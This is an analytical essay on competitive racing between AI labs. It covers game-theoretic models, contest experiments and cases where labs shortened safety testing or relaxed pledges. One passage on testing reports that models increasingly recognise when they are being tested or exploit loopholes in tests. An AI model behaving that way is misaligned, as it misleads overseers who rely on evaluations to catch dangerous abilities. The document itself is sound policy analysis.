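The left side is the danger one lab adds by arriving a month earlier. On the right, r is the gain from being paid sooner, and the rest is the gain in expected prize. A lab that is level with its rivals has a 1/N chance of winning, so (N − 1)/N is the chance it can still take from them. κ is how quickly a head start takes it, and π is how much of the industry's value is at stake. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

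V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Gan calls their sum, 8.25%, the hurdle. A lab will delay another month only if that would remove more danger than the hurdle.

If a rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. When labs slow down together, none gains at another's expense, so the only drawback of waiting is that the prize comes later. Together, the labs also bear all the danger they create. The labs in the model would then spend 0.06% of their computing power on research and take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

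### What a smaller prize does

Gan solved the model again with the contest half as decisive, twice as decisive, and with no contest at all. The research shares, months and catastrophe risks in the table below are Gan's results, and the other figures come from the formulas. The fourth column gives the chance that a lab wins the prize when it is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals.

| Case | κ per month | Hurdle, per month | Wins with a year's lead | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
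|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contest | 0 | 0.75% | 33% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half as decisive | 0.0375 | 4.5% | 44% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 0.075 | 8.3% | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice as decisive | 0.15 | 15.8% | 75% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Halving κ cuts research by more than four-fifths, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ makes little difference to the risk because the labs have nothing left to take from customers once research uses everything except the 5% for safety.

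In between, small changes in κ, the value of being early, have a large effect on how much computing power labs spend on research. Gan found that labs would spend 25% of their computing power on research at a κ of 0.061 and 75% at a κ of 0.082, which is about a third higher. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 66% to 79%.

The baseline is far from a winner-take-all race. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were level. A typical recent lead of seven weeks would raise a lab's chance from 33% to 36%. In this model, labs can spend half their computing power on research without holding extravagant beliefs about the advantage of being first.

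### Reading the numbers as beliefs

The labs in Gan's paper know how much an early arrival helps and how large the prize is, so the paper does not model mistaken beliefs. A natural extension, which Gan doesn't make, is to treat κ and π as what the labs believe, whether or not they are right. This makes sense because a lab can act only on the odds it expects, and the danger depends on what it does. On this reading, the table shows what would happen if all three labs adopted a different belief at the same time. If only one of them did, its rivals would slow down much less.

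A lab could overestimate the value of being first by overrating either how much arriving early raises its chance of winning (κ) or how much of the industry is at stake (π). The racing condition depends only on their product, so halving either has the same effect. But π, the prize share, falls more slowly than the prize. In the example, reducing the prize from $300 billion to $150 billion lowers π from one half to one third, and the hurdle only to about 5.8%. The prize would have to fall to $100 billion to halve π.

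Doubling every value in the example would leave π and the race unchanged, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. SpaceX's claim that the AI market is worth $26.5 trillion would affect the race only if it raised the share that labs expect the winner to get.

Correcting an extreme belief might also have no effect on how hard labs race. Suppose a leader shared Schillace's view that a few weeks can decide the winner, and thought that a four-week lead over two rivals tied with each other wins 90% of the time. That implies a κ of about 3.1, roughly 40 times Gan's figure. If new evidence cut that estimate by 90%, κ would still be 0.31, twice the value at which labs in the model already race as hard as they can.

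### How much rests on assumptions

Gan took the 50% research share as given, calculated that the value of a month at that share is 8.3%, and chose the κ that would make labs stop there. That κ shows what labs would have to expect for such a race to make sense. It isn't evidence that they do expect it, because Gan didn't estimate it from anything labs have said or done.

κ also includes the effect of any other reason to hurry. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and have no debts or computing contracts to pay. If real labs hurry partly because they fear losing existing customers or because their bills are due, this method attributes that hurry to eagerness to win the prize.

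The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. When Gan ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the value of a month at 50% research fell to 1.7%. By Gan's formula, a κ of about 0.01 is then enough to explain the race. At that κ, a lab that was a year ahead would win 36% of the time instead of 33%. So if labs think the race is less dangerous, they can expect less from winning and still race.

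If the risk from a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even if arriving early didn't help them win, because they discount the future and disregard the danger they cause to others. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not for a full-speed race, which should be riskier. If lab leaders think the race itself carries a similar risk, correcting their view of the prize would not bring research below half of their computing power.

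The length of the takeoff period matters too. If it would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. When Gan held κ at 0.075 and varied the length, labs spent the maximum 95% on research for periods of 9 or 12 months, and 33% for a period of 36 months. Median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model range from 9 to 18 months.

The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, or 69% when the danger is 25%. If each lab first had to count all the danger its own research adds, research would already fall to 3.1%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the gap. The contest and the labs' neglect of the danger they add multiply each other, so a lab that counts a third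 of the danger has three times as much reason to chase the prize. The larger figures are the relevant ones for a change of belief, because a lab that stopped expecting a prize for speed would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it creates.

Gan's model fixes safety research at 5%, so labs in it can speed up but can't cut their testing. Speeding up increases the danger because safety knowledge has less time to accumulate. When Gan required every lab to spend 25% on safety, the labs raised research from 50% to 75% and devoted less to customers. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75% to 54%.

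### When a smaller prize only makes restraint possible

In Gan's model, labs slow down a little for each small reduction in the prize. The response is more abrupt in a model from the research organisation RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that stays at the normal pace while the other accelerates still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first.

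Accelerating alone pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 50, x is 0.3 and c is 6. Accelerating alone adds 10 to a country's expected payoff and subtracts 6, so each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries thought that arriving first was worth only 25 more than arriving second, accelerating alone would add 5 and still subtract 6, so neither would want to accelerate first.

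But neither country would want to slow down alone. Once one accelerates, both bear the consequences, and the other would only lower its own chance of arriving first by holding back. The same modest beliefs can therefore lead both countries to hurry or neither to do so. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way, and acknowledge that an advantage for the second mover would change the result.

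We can't tell from lab leaders' statements which situation they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause, so both men could have given the same answers even if each would break an agreement at the first opportunity. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce its model.

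*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster that ruins both rises as the more advanced firm goes further. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that always thinks its rival is about to stop, and so overestimates the lead it would gain by continuing. It stops only when the chance of disaster is at least as great as the percentage increase in profits it expects from continuing. For example, if a month's progress would raise its profits by 3% while the rival stood still, it stops once the monthly chance of disaster reaches 3%.

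They prove that real rivals would never go further than this deluded firm if they see each other's decisions at once and know that they are all rational. The limit no longer holds if firms learn too late that a rival has stopped. It also depends on how much profit firms expect from a lead, so if both overestimated that profit, the limit would move further out.

### Racing without a final prize

The later model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. These profits are much closer to extra sales during a lead than to a lasting market share. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it.

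Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm developing at full speed increases its own profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety, so racing adds five points of growth. If the yearly danger of being ahead of safety is below 5%, the firms can't sustain a slowdown, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

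A firm deciding alone whether to race against a rival that always races compares something different. Its own extra speed is worth 10 points of profit growth, half of the 20%. If the danger is above 10% a year, it does better to slow down even while the rival races on, and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 10%, both outcomes are possible. With g for the speed of safety, α for the effect of a firm's progress on its own profits and β for the effect on its rival's, the two boundaries are

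(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

In this model, a lab that correctly expects its lead to bring only temporary sales can still race if the danger is too low to outweigh them. Overestimating those sales (a higher α) raises both boundaries, so the firms would race despite greater danger. A higher β, meaning that a rival's progress hurts a firm more, lowers the first boundary and leaves the second unchanged. This makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain, because the firms gain less by racing together.

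These boundaries depend on the assumptions that profits grow exponentially with capability and that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about harm to society.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing to artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose from it on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

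An invented example shows how this can be rational. Four firms race for a $500 billion prize, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that each would count as a $1 trillion loss. Each firm has an equal share of the 80% chance that somebody wins safely, so it has a 20% chance of the prize, worth $100 billion. Its expected loss from a catastrophe is $200 billion, so it expects to lose $100 billion by racing. If it left, the other three would still race, and the chance of catastrophe might fall to 18%. The firm would then expect to lose $180 billion and have no chance of the prize, so it stays.

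In this model, a firm can suffer a loss even if it stays out of the race, whereas in Gan's a catastrophe only takes away what a lab has. This loss also affects how much a mistaken belief about the prize matters. If the firm learned that the prize was worth $250 billion instead of $500 billion, it would expect to lose $150 billion by racing, but would still race because it would expect to lose more by staying out. It would leave only if the prize were below $100 billion, a fifth of what it had believed. The University of Chicago lists the enormous value of being first among the model's starting assumptions, so the result can't show that firms believe this or that they are wrong to.

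The number of firms also affects speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the firms shift from safety to speed. Gan finds a similar result when each additional lab brings its own computing power. In Gan's model, two racing labs use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four use 95% and face an 81% chance. If these models are right, a new competitor can raise the danger even if no one's estimate of the prize changes.

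## Does the pressure come from the prize or from the fear of falling behind?

A lab may hurry because it hopes to win customers by being first, or because it fears losing the customers it already has. If labs hurry mostly out of fear, telling their leaders that being first is worth less than they think might not slow the labs down. The two motives are hard to separate, though, because the customers one lab gains by being first are often customers another lab loses.

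Economists have studied the same problem in the disk-drive industry, where the company whose drives stored the most data in a given space could take customers from its rivals. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model, the trailing company has the stronger reason to innovate, and Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk-drive makers found that trailing companies did tend to innovate more.

Suppose two companies hold 60% and 40% of a market, and whichever makes the next better drive will end up with 65%. The leader gains only 5 points by making it, while the laggard gains 25. But if the laggard makes it, the leader drops to 35% and loses 25 points, so the difference between winning and losing is 30 points for both companies. A leader that thinks nobody is close to a better drive can take its time. If it thinks the laggard is about to succeed, it has as much at stake as the laggard does, and most of that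 is market share it fears losing. Learning that a better drive moves fewer customers than expected would reduce both an executive's hope of gain and fear of loss.

Other evidence on laggards is mixed. Some studies find that the winner of one patent race goes on to innovate more, and in some economic models, companies that are very far behind give up. In AI, open-weight models have stayed three or four months behind the best closed ones since 2023, so their makers have neither caught up nor dropped out. A company that innovates harder doesn't necessarily test less, and the disk-drive studies don't cover safety.

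### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. The volunteers had to choose between speed and safety. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. In each round, players also earned one unit each if both played safe and two each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

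Only winners could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

These rules gave players a strong reason to match an unsafe rival. In a nine-round race, the expected length under the rules, someone who always played safe against a rival who always played unsafe would earn about five units. Someone who always played unsafe against the same rival would tie and earn on average 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and seven in the 90% group.

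Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose safe moves more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, about 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results led them to revise their model, and there 64% of moves were unsafe. The difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

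They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people played unsafe more often after a rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. This may not all be copying, because two people who both like unsafe moves will seem to copy each other even if neither is reacting. Another version allowed each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. In that version, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

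The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe moves than players who were ahead. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis took account of each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another. This may be because unsafe moves had put them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns came from exploring the data and don't show what caused a player's choice.

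The prize was 100 units in every race, so the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely for a smaller prize, or if they had believed it to be smaller. The prize was worth about 11 units a round, while a round's own payments were worth at most 2.4. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a closely related game and separates races for a large prize within reach from races in which most of the gain comes step by step. In that model, developers in the first kind of race may need regulation to make them safer, while those in the second can be too cautious. The experiment was a race of the first kind. Players who answered an unsafe move with another may well have been afraid of falling behind, but that was a fear of losing the prize.

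The participants were also competing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner, unlike an accident at a real lab.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent check on their experiment.

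The rival's last move best predicted what people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position.

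These models may not have understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. So the race results are poor evidence about how companies behave. They do show that players with identical incentives can behave very differently, which is a reason not to assume that lab executives would behave like online volunteers.

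### Contests that changed what the winner takes

Other experiments have varied the reward. Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier contest experiments reports that people often take more risk when the contest is closer to winner-take-all, and when they are unlikely to win. In one laboratory contest, people could choose how widely their own results would vary, and they chose a wider spread when the rewards were more unequal. So the size of the winner's share seems to affect behaviour, at least when people know what it is.

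Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests in which the best performance always won with contests in which a better performance only raised a player's chance of winning, as buying more tickets does in a lottery. This difference is close to what Gan calls contest sensitivity. Players competed in groups of two or eight in each version, and they were especially prone to take more risk when there were eight of them and the best performance always won. Only three labs have set records on Epoch's index, so a belief that the best model always wins may affect them less than it would in a crowded field.

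A larger winner's share may also make people work harder, which for a lab would mean working faster. In Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin's *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2023), a theoretical paper still in draft, contestants choose both their effort and how much to gamble, and they work hardest when the winner gets the whole reward.

Players who took risks in most of these contests were risking their own results, while a lab that cuts its testing also risks other people's safety. People may be either more careful or less careful with others' safety than with their own results.

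### Do short leads make labs hurry more?

Recent leads in model quality have lasted about seven weeks. Such short leads could give labs a reason to relax, since they are worth less than long ones. They could also give labs a reason to hurry, since three weeks of extra testing would use up 43% of a seven-week lead but only 6% of a year-long lead.

Measuring a delay as a percentage of a lab's lead is misleading, because the lab's actual loss is money. Suppose a lab has a finished model that would bring in an extra $100 million a week until a rival matches it, and the date of the rival's release is fixed. If the lab waits three weeks, it loses $300 million whether the rival is seven weeks away or 52. If it waits 26 weeks, it loses $2.6 billion when the rival is a year away, but only $700 million when the rival is seven weeks away, because the extra sales would have ended after seven weeks anyway.

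| Delay | Rival 7 weeks away | Rival 52 weeks away | Rival 7 weeks away, and each week behind costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 7 weeks | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 26 weeks | $0.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

A few weeks of testing costs a lab $300 million whether its lead is short or long, and a long delay costs less when the lead is short. A lab with a year's lead could afford the $300 million more easily, which matters if it is short of cash, because it would still earn $4.9 billion before the rival arrived.

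The last column shows what changes if a lab loses sales while it is behind. In general,

cost of delay = v × weeks of lead lost + w × weeks spent behind

where v is the extra weekly sales from being ahead and w is the weekly loss from being behind. If the two are equal, the length of the lead makes no difference to the cost. If being behind costs twice as much as being ahead brings in, a 26-week delay costs $4.5 billion when the rival is seven weeks away, far more than when it is a year away. In that case short leads do make long delays more expensive, and a lab would be right to be afraid of them.

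Nobody has published a good estimate of w. Anthropic kept gaining business customers through most of the 19 months in which other labs led Epoch's general index, which suggests that a lab can trail on general ability without losing much. A coding lab that fell behind on coding might lose far more.

The argument that short leads make labs hurry is much stronger if being first matters in itself. Suppose the first lab to arrive also wins a lasting market share worth $10 billion, and the rival is equally likely to arrive on any day in the next 14 weeks. During a three-week delay, the rival has a 21% chance of arriving first. The delay therefore costs the lab an average of $2.1 billion of the lasting share's value, seven times what it costs in sales. If the rival is certain to be at least ten months away, a three-week delay puts none of the lasting share at risk.

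A leader who learned that leads are short, but still believed the first lab keeps its customers, would therefore have more reason to hurry. If the leader also learned that customers don't stay, the $300 million would be their only worry.

### When companies wait for each other

Companies may also have a reason to go second. A new product's release shows everyone whether it is dangerous, so a company that waits can learn this without taking the risk itself. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now, or test it privately and decide later. A company that releases a dangerous system pays for part of the harm and can then withdraw it. A company that releases a safe one first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters, and the first-mover advantage is the amount by which its share exceeds half.

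A made-up example using their formulas shows how this advantage can decide the outcome. Suppose the two companies' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are dangerous, and the chance that both are dangerous is 62%. A safe system earns $1 billion in each of two periods, shared if both companies are selling, and a dangerous release costs $1 billion in liability, also shared. Private testing catches 80% of dangerous systems. The table shows each company's average profit, depending on how much of the market the first mover keeps.

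| First mover keeps | Both release now | Release while the rival waits | Wait while the rival releases | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $70 million | $102 million | $38 million | $78 million |
| 60% | $70 million | −$12 million | $152 million | $78 million |

If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, releasing now pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies release, even though each would earn more if both waited. If the first mover keeps 60%, waiting pays better whatever the rival does. A company that waits while its rival releases has a 38% chance of learning that the system is safe, and can then take 40% of the market without having risked anything.

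A small change in the danger produces a race driven only by fear. Suppose the chance of danger is 63.5% and the first mover keeps 90%. If a company expects its rival to wait, it should wait too, because it would earn $68 million by waiting and $59 million by releasing. If it expects its rival to release, it should also release, because it would earn $48 million instead of $37 million. Both companies might then rush because each expects the other to, even though both would rather wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. The fear still depends on the first-mover advantage, because if the first mover kept only 60%, a company whose rival had released would earn $146 million by waiting.

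If private testing is poor, both companies may also hold back when they would earn more in total if one released, because each hopes the other will go first. Choi and colleagues show that society would still prefer both to wait if a disaster would do enough harm.

This case requires a very high chance of danger. When the liability for a dangerous system equals the profit from a safe one, as here, both companies release immediately if the chance of danger is below 50%, however small the first-mover advantage. Above about 67%, changing the advantage no longer turns waiting into racing. If liability were nine times the profit, the 50% threshold would fall to 10%. In this model, a lab that thinks its system is probably safe and expects to pay little if it isn't has no reason to wait.

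The model also assumes that a release reveals any danger quickly and that the company can then withdraw the product. A lab can shut off an AI model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

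## Has competition led labs to test less before release?

Labs have shortened safety testing or loosened safety promises several times since 2024, and the people involved have usually mentioned competition. That is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that labs overrate being first, because rivals can make a lab hurry for many other reasons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for catastrophic risks, describes its testing in detail. Staff first work out who might use a model to cause mass harm and what help that person would need, for example in making a biological weapon. They then check whether the model can give that help, using a version without the training that makes it refuse, since an attacker might get round the refusals or steal the model. They also estimate how much more capable the model might become before the next round of tests. If they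 can't show that it is well below a set danger level, Anthropic has to add safeguards, which testers try to break. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide what to do within about a month.

The number of days between finishing a model and releasing it can be a misleading measure of testing. A lab can test an early version for weeks and the final one for days, and an automated test can finish in hours what once took people a week. A fair comparison would also include how long outside evaluators had the model and how long the people who decided to release it had the results.

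Labs also learn less from a given number of days of testing than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Models now more often recognise that they are being tested, or exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Anthropic (2026) described a related difficulty with biology when it revised its policy. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

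Testing still affects releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Three people familiar with the work said that some safety staff felt pressure to rush to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its new rules for testing for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

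OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the company would not do it that way again. His team had held practice runs in the weeks before and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The single week therefore understates the work that went into the tests, but not the time available for thinking about the results. The team had to warn the advisers who review the results that they would have little time to do so.

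The team had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a real safeguard, but the results could change only which version OpenAI launched, not when. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its public safety document for the model, came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

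Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so the rush may have done no harm. It also may not have been unusual. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI that February, before the GPT-4o tests, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates for earlier products.

The Post's reporters gave no reason for the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so its leaders may have wanted to get ahead of Google's announcements. If so, they were seeking a week's attention, which is very different from expecting to gain a lasting share of the market.

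### OpenAI and Google in 2025

After releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. People who knew about the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both explanations could be true, and the drop in testing time is consistent with either.

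The timing fits a race, since OpenAI's o3 took first place on Epoch AI's index back from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that same month. OpenAI can't have planned o3 as a response to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it announced o3 in December 2024, before Google was ahead. But it may have hurried the last stage before release.

Google did not publish its safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model, which it had labelled experimental. This late reporting isn't evidence that Google tested late or too little.

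Also in April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version lets it relax its safeguards if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly what it is doing. The clause would apply whether or not OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI's most likely motive is fear of losing ground to a competitor that spends less on safety.

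### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the 2025 version, if Anthropic had a model that needed stronger protection against theft than it could yet provide, it would not train equally capable models and would "pause training" until the protection was in place. It also promised to replace a released model with a weaker one if no temporary measure made the released model safe enough.

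Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its current safeguards, but most of the stronger protections that future models might need have become recommendations to the industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These protections include security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model.

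Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix about competitors. The promises apply to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon | To show by a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
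| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | To be at least as safe as they are | Yes, until it is |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A rival is close behind or ahead, with weak safeguards | Nothing beyond its ordinary plans | No promise |

The last row is inferred from what the appendix leaves out, and it describes the situation in which race pressure is strongest. The first row follows the same logic as the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lab can be as careful as its lead allows. Leads have been short, so Anthropic would seldom be in that row for long. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the July version kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

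The old pledge had conditions too, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of its danger levels without equivalent protections, and it promised to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has reversed its starting point, from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

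### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic describes a collective action problem, in which one lab's caution achieves little unless others are cautious too. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

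The company gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its danger levels had proved ambiguous, so it could not persuade other companies and governments to act by showing that one had clearly been crossed. The American political climate had turned against regulation. And the strongest safeguards might be more than any single company could put in place. RAND says that meeting its security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

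Anthropic emphasized competition more when it spoke to the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

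Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points first to faults in the old policy. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a model at the next danger level would have needed protection against thieves working for governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without a pause, possibly for years, or an equally large sacrifice. Declaring that a model had reached that level could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

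If Karnofsky is right, competition can weaken testing without shortening it, because the testers do all the work but their employer can't accept one of the possible results. On this view, dropping the pledge should make the assessments more honest.

But any rule with serious consequences creates the same pressure, and a company can also relieve it by letting outsiders judge the results. Anthropic has done this only a little. It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed too much from the public version for readers to judge its conclusions. It asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. Because the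 reports don't accompany each release, a model could be on sale before any reviewer had assessed it.

### The critics

Some people had thought the pledge was binding and felt misled. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. A third argued that Anthropic had never committed to anything if it could rewrite the rules whenever they became inconvenient.

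Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. Anthropic's own wording supports the critics here, since it wrote in 2023 that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*.

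One commenter suspected a financial motive, complaining that nobody had mentioned the interests that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, had in Anthropic's coming share sale. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that the Wall Street Journal oversimplified by attributing the change to competitive pressure, but that its account "doesn't seem wrong".

Williams and Freund first viewed Anthropic's policy change negatively but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon when it mattered. They also value the new risk reports. Their main worries are that Anthropic will largely be assessing its own work, that it will be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming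 more open. The last worry matters for the whole industry because 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures are still voluntary.

### What were the motives?

| Case | What the lab reduced | The lab's explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests of the final model, to one week | A week was enough, but the timing was poor | A fixed launch date, perhaps set with Google in mind |
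| OpenAI's tests, 2025 | Testing time, from months to days | Automation | Competition |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Its promise to keep safeguards whatever others do | A careless rival would change the risks | Fear of losing ground |
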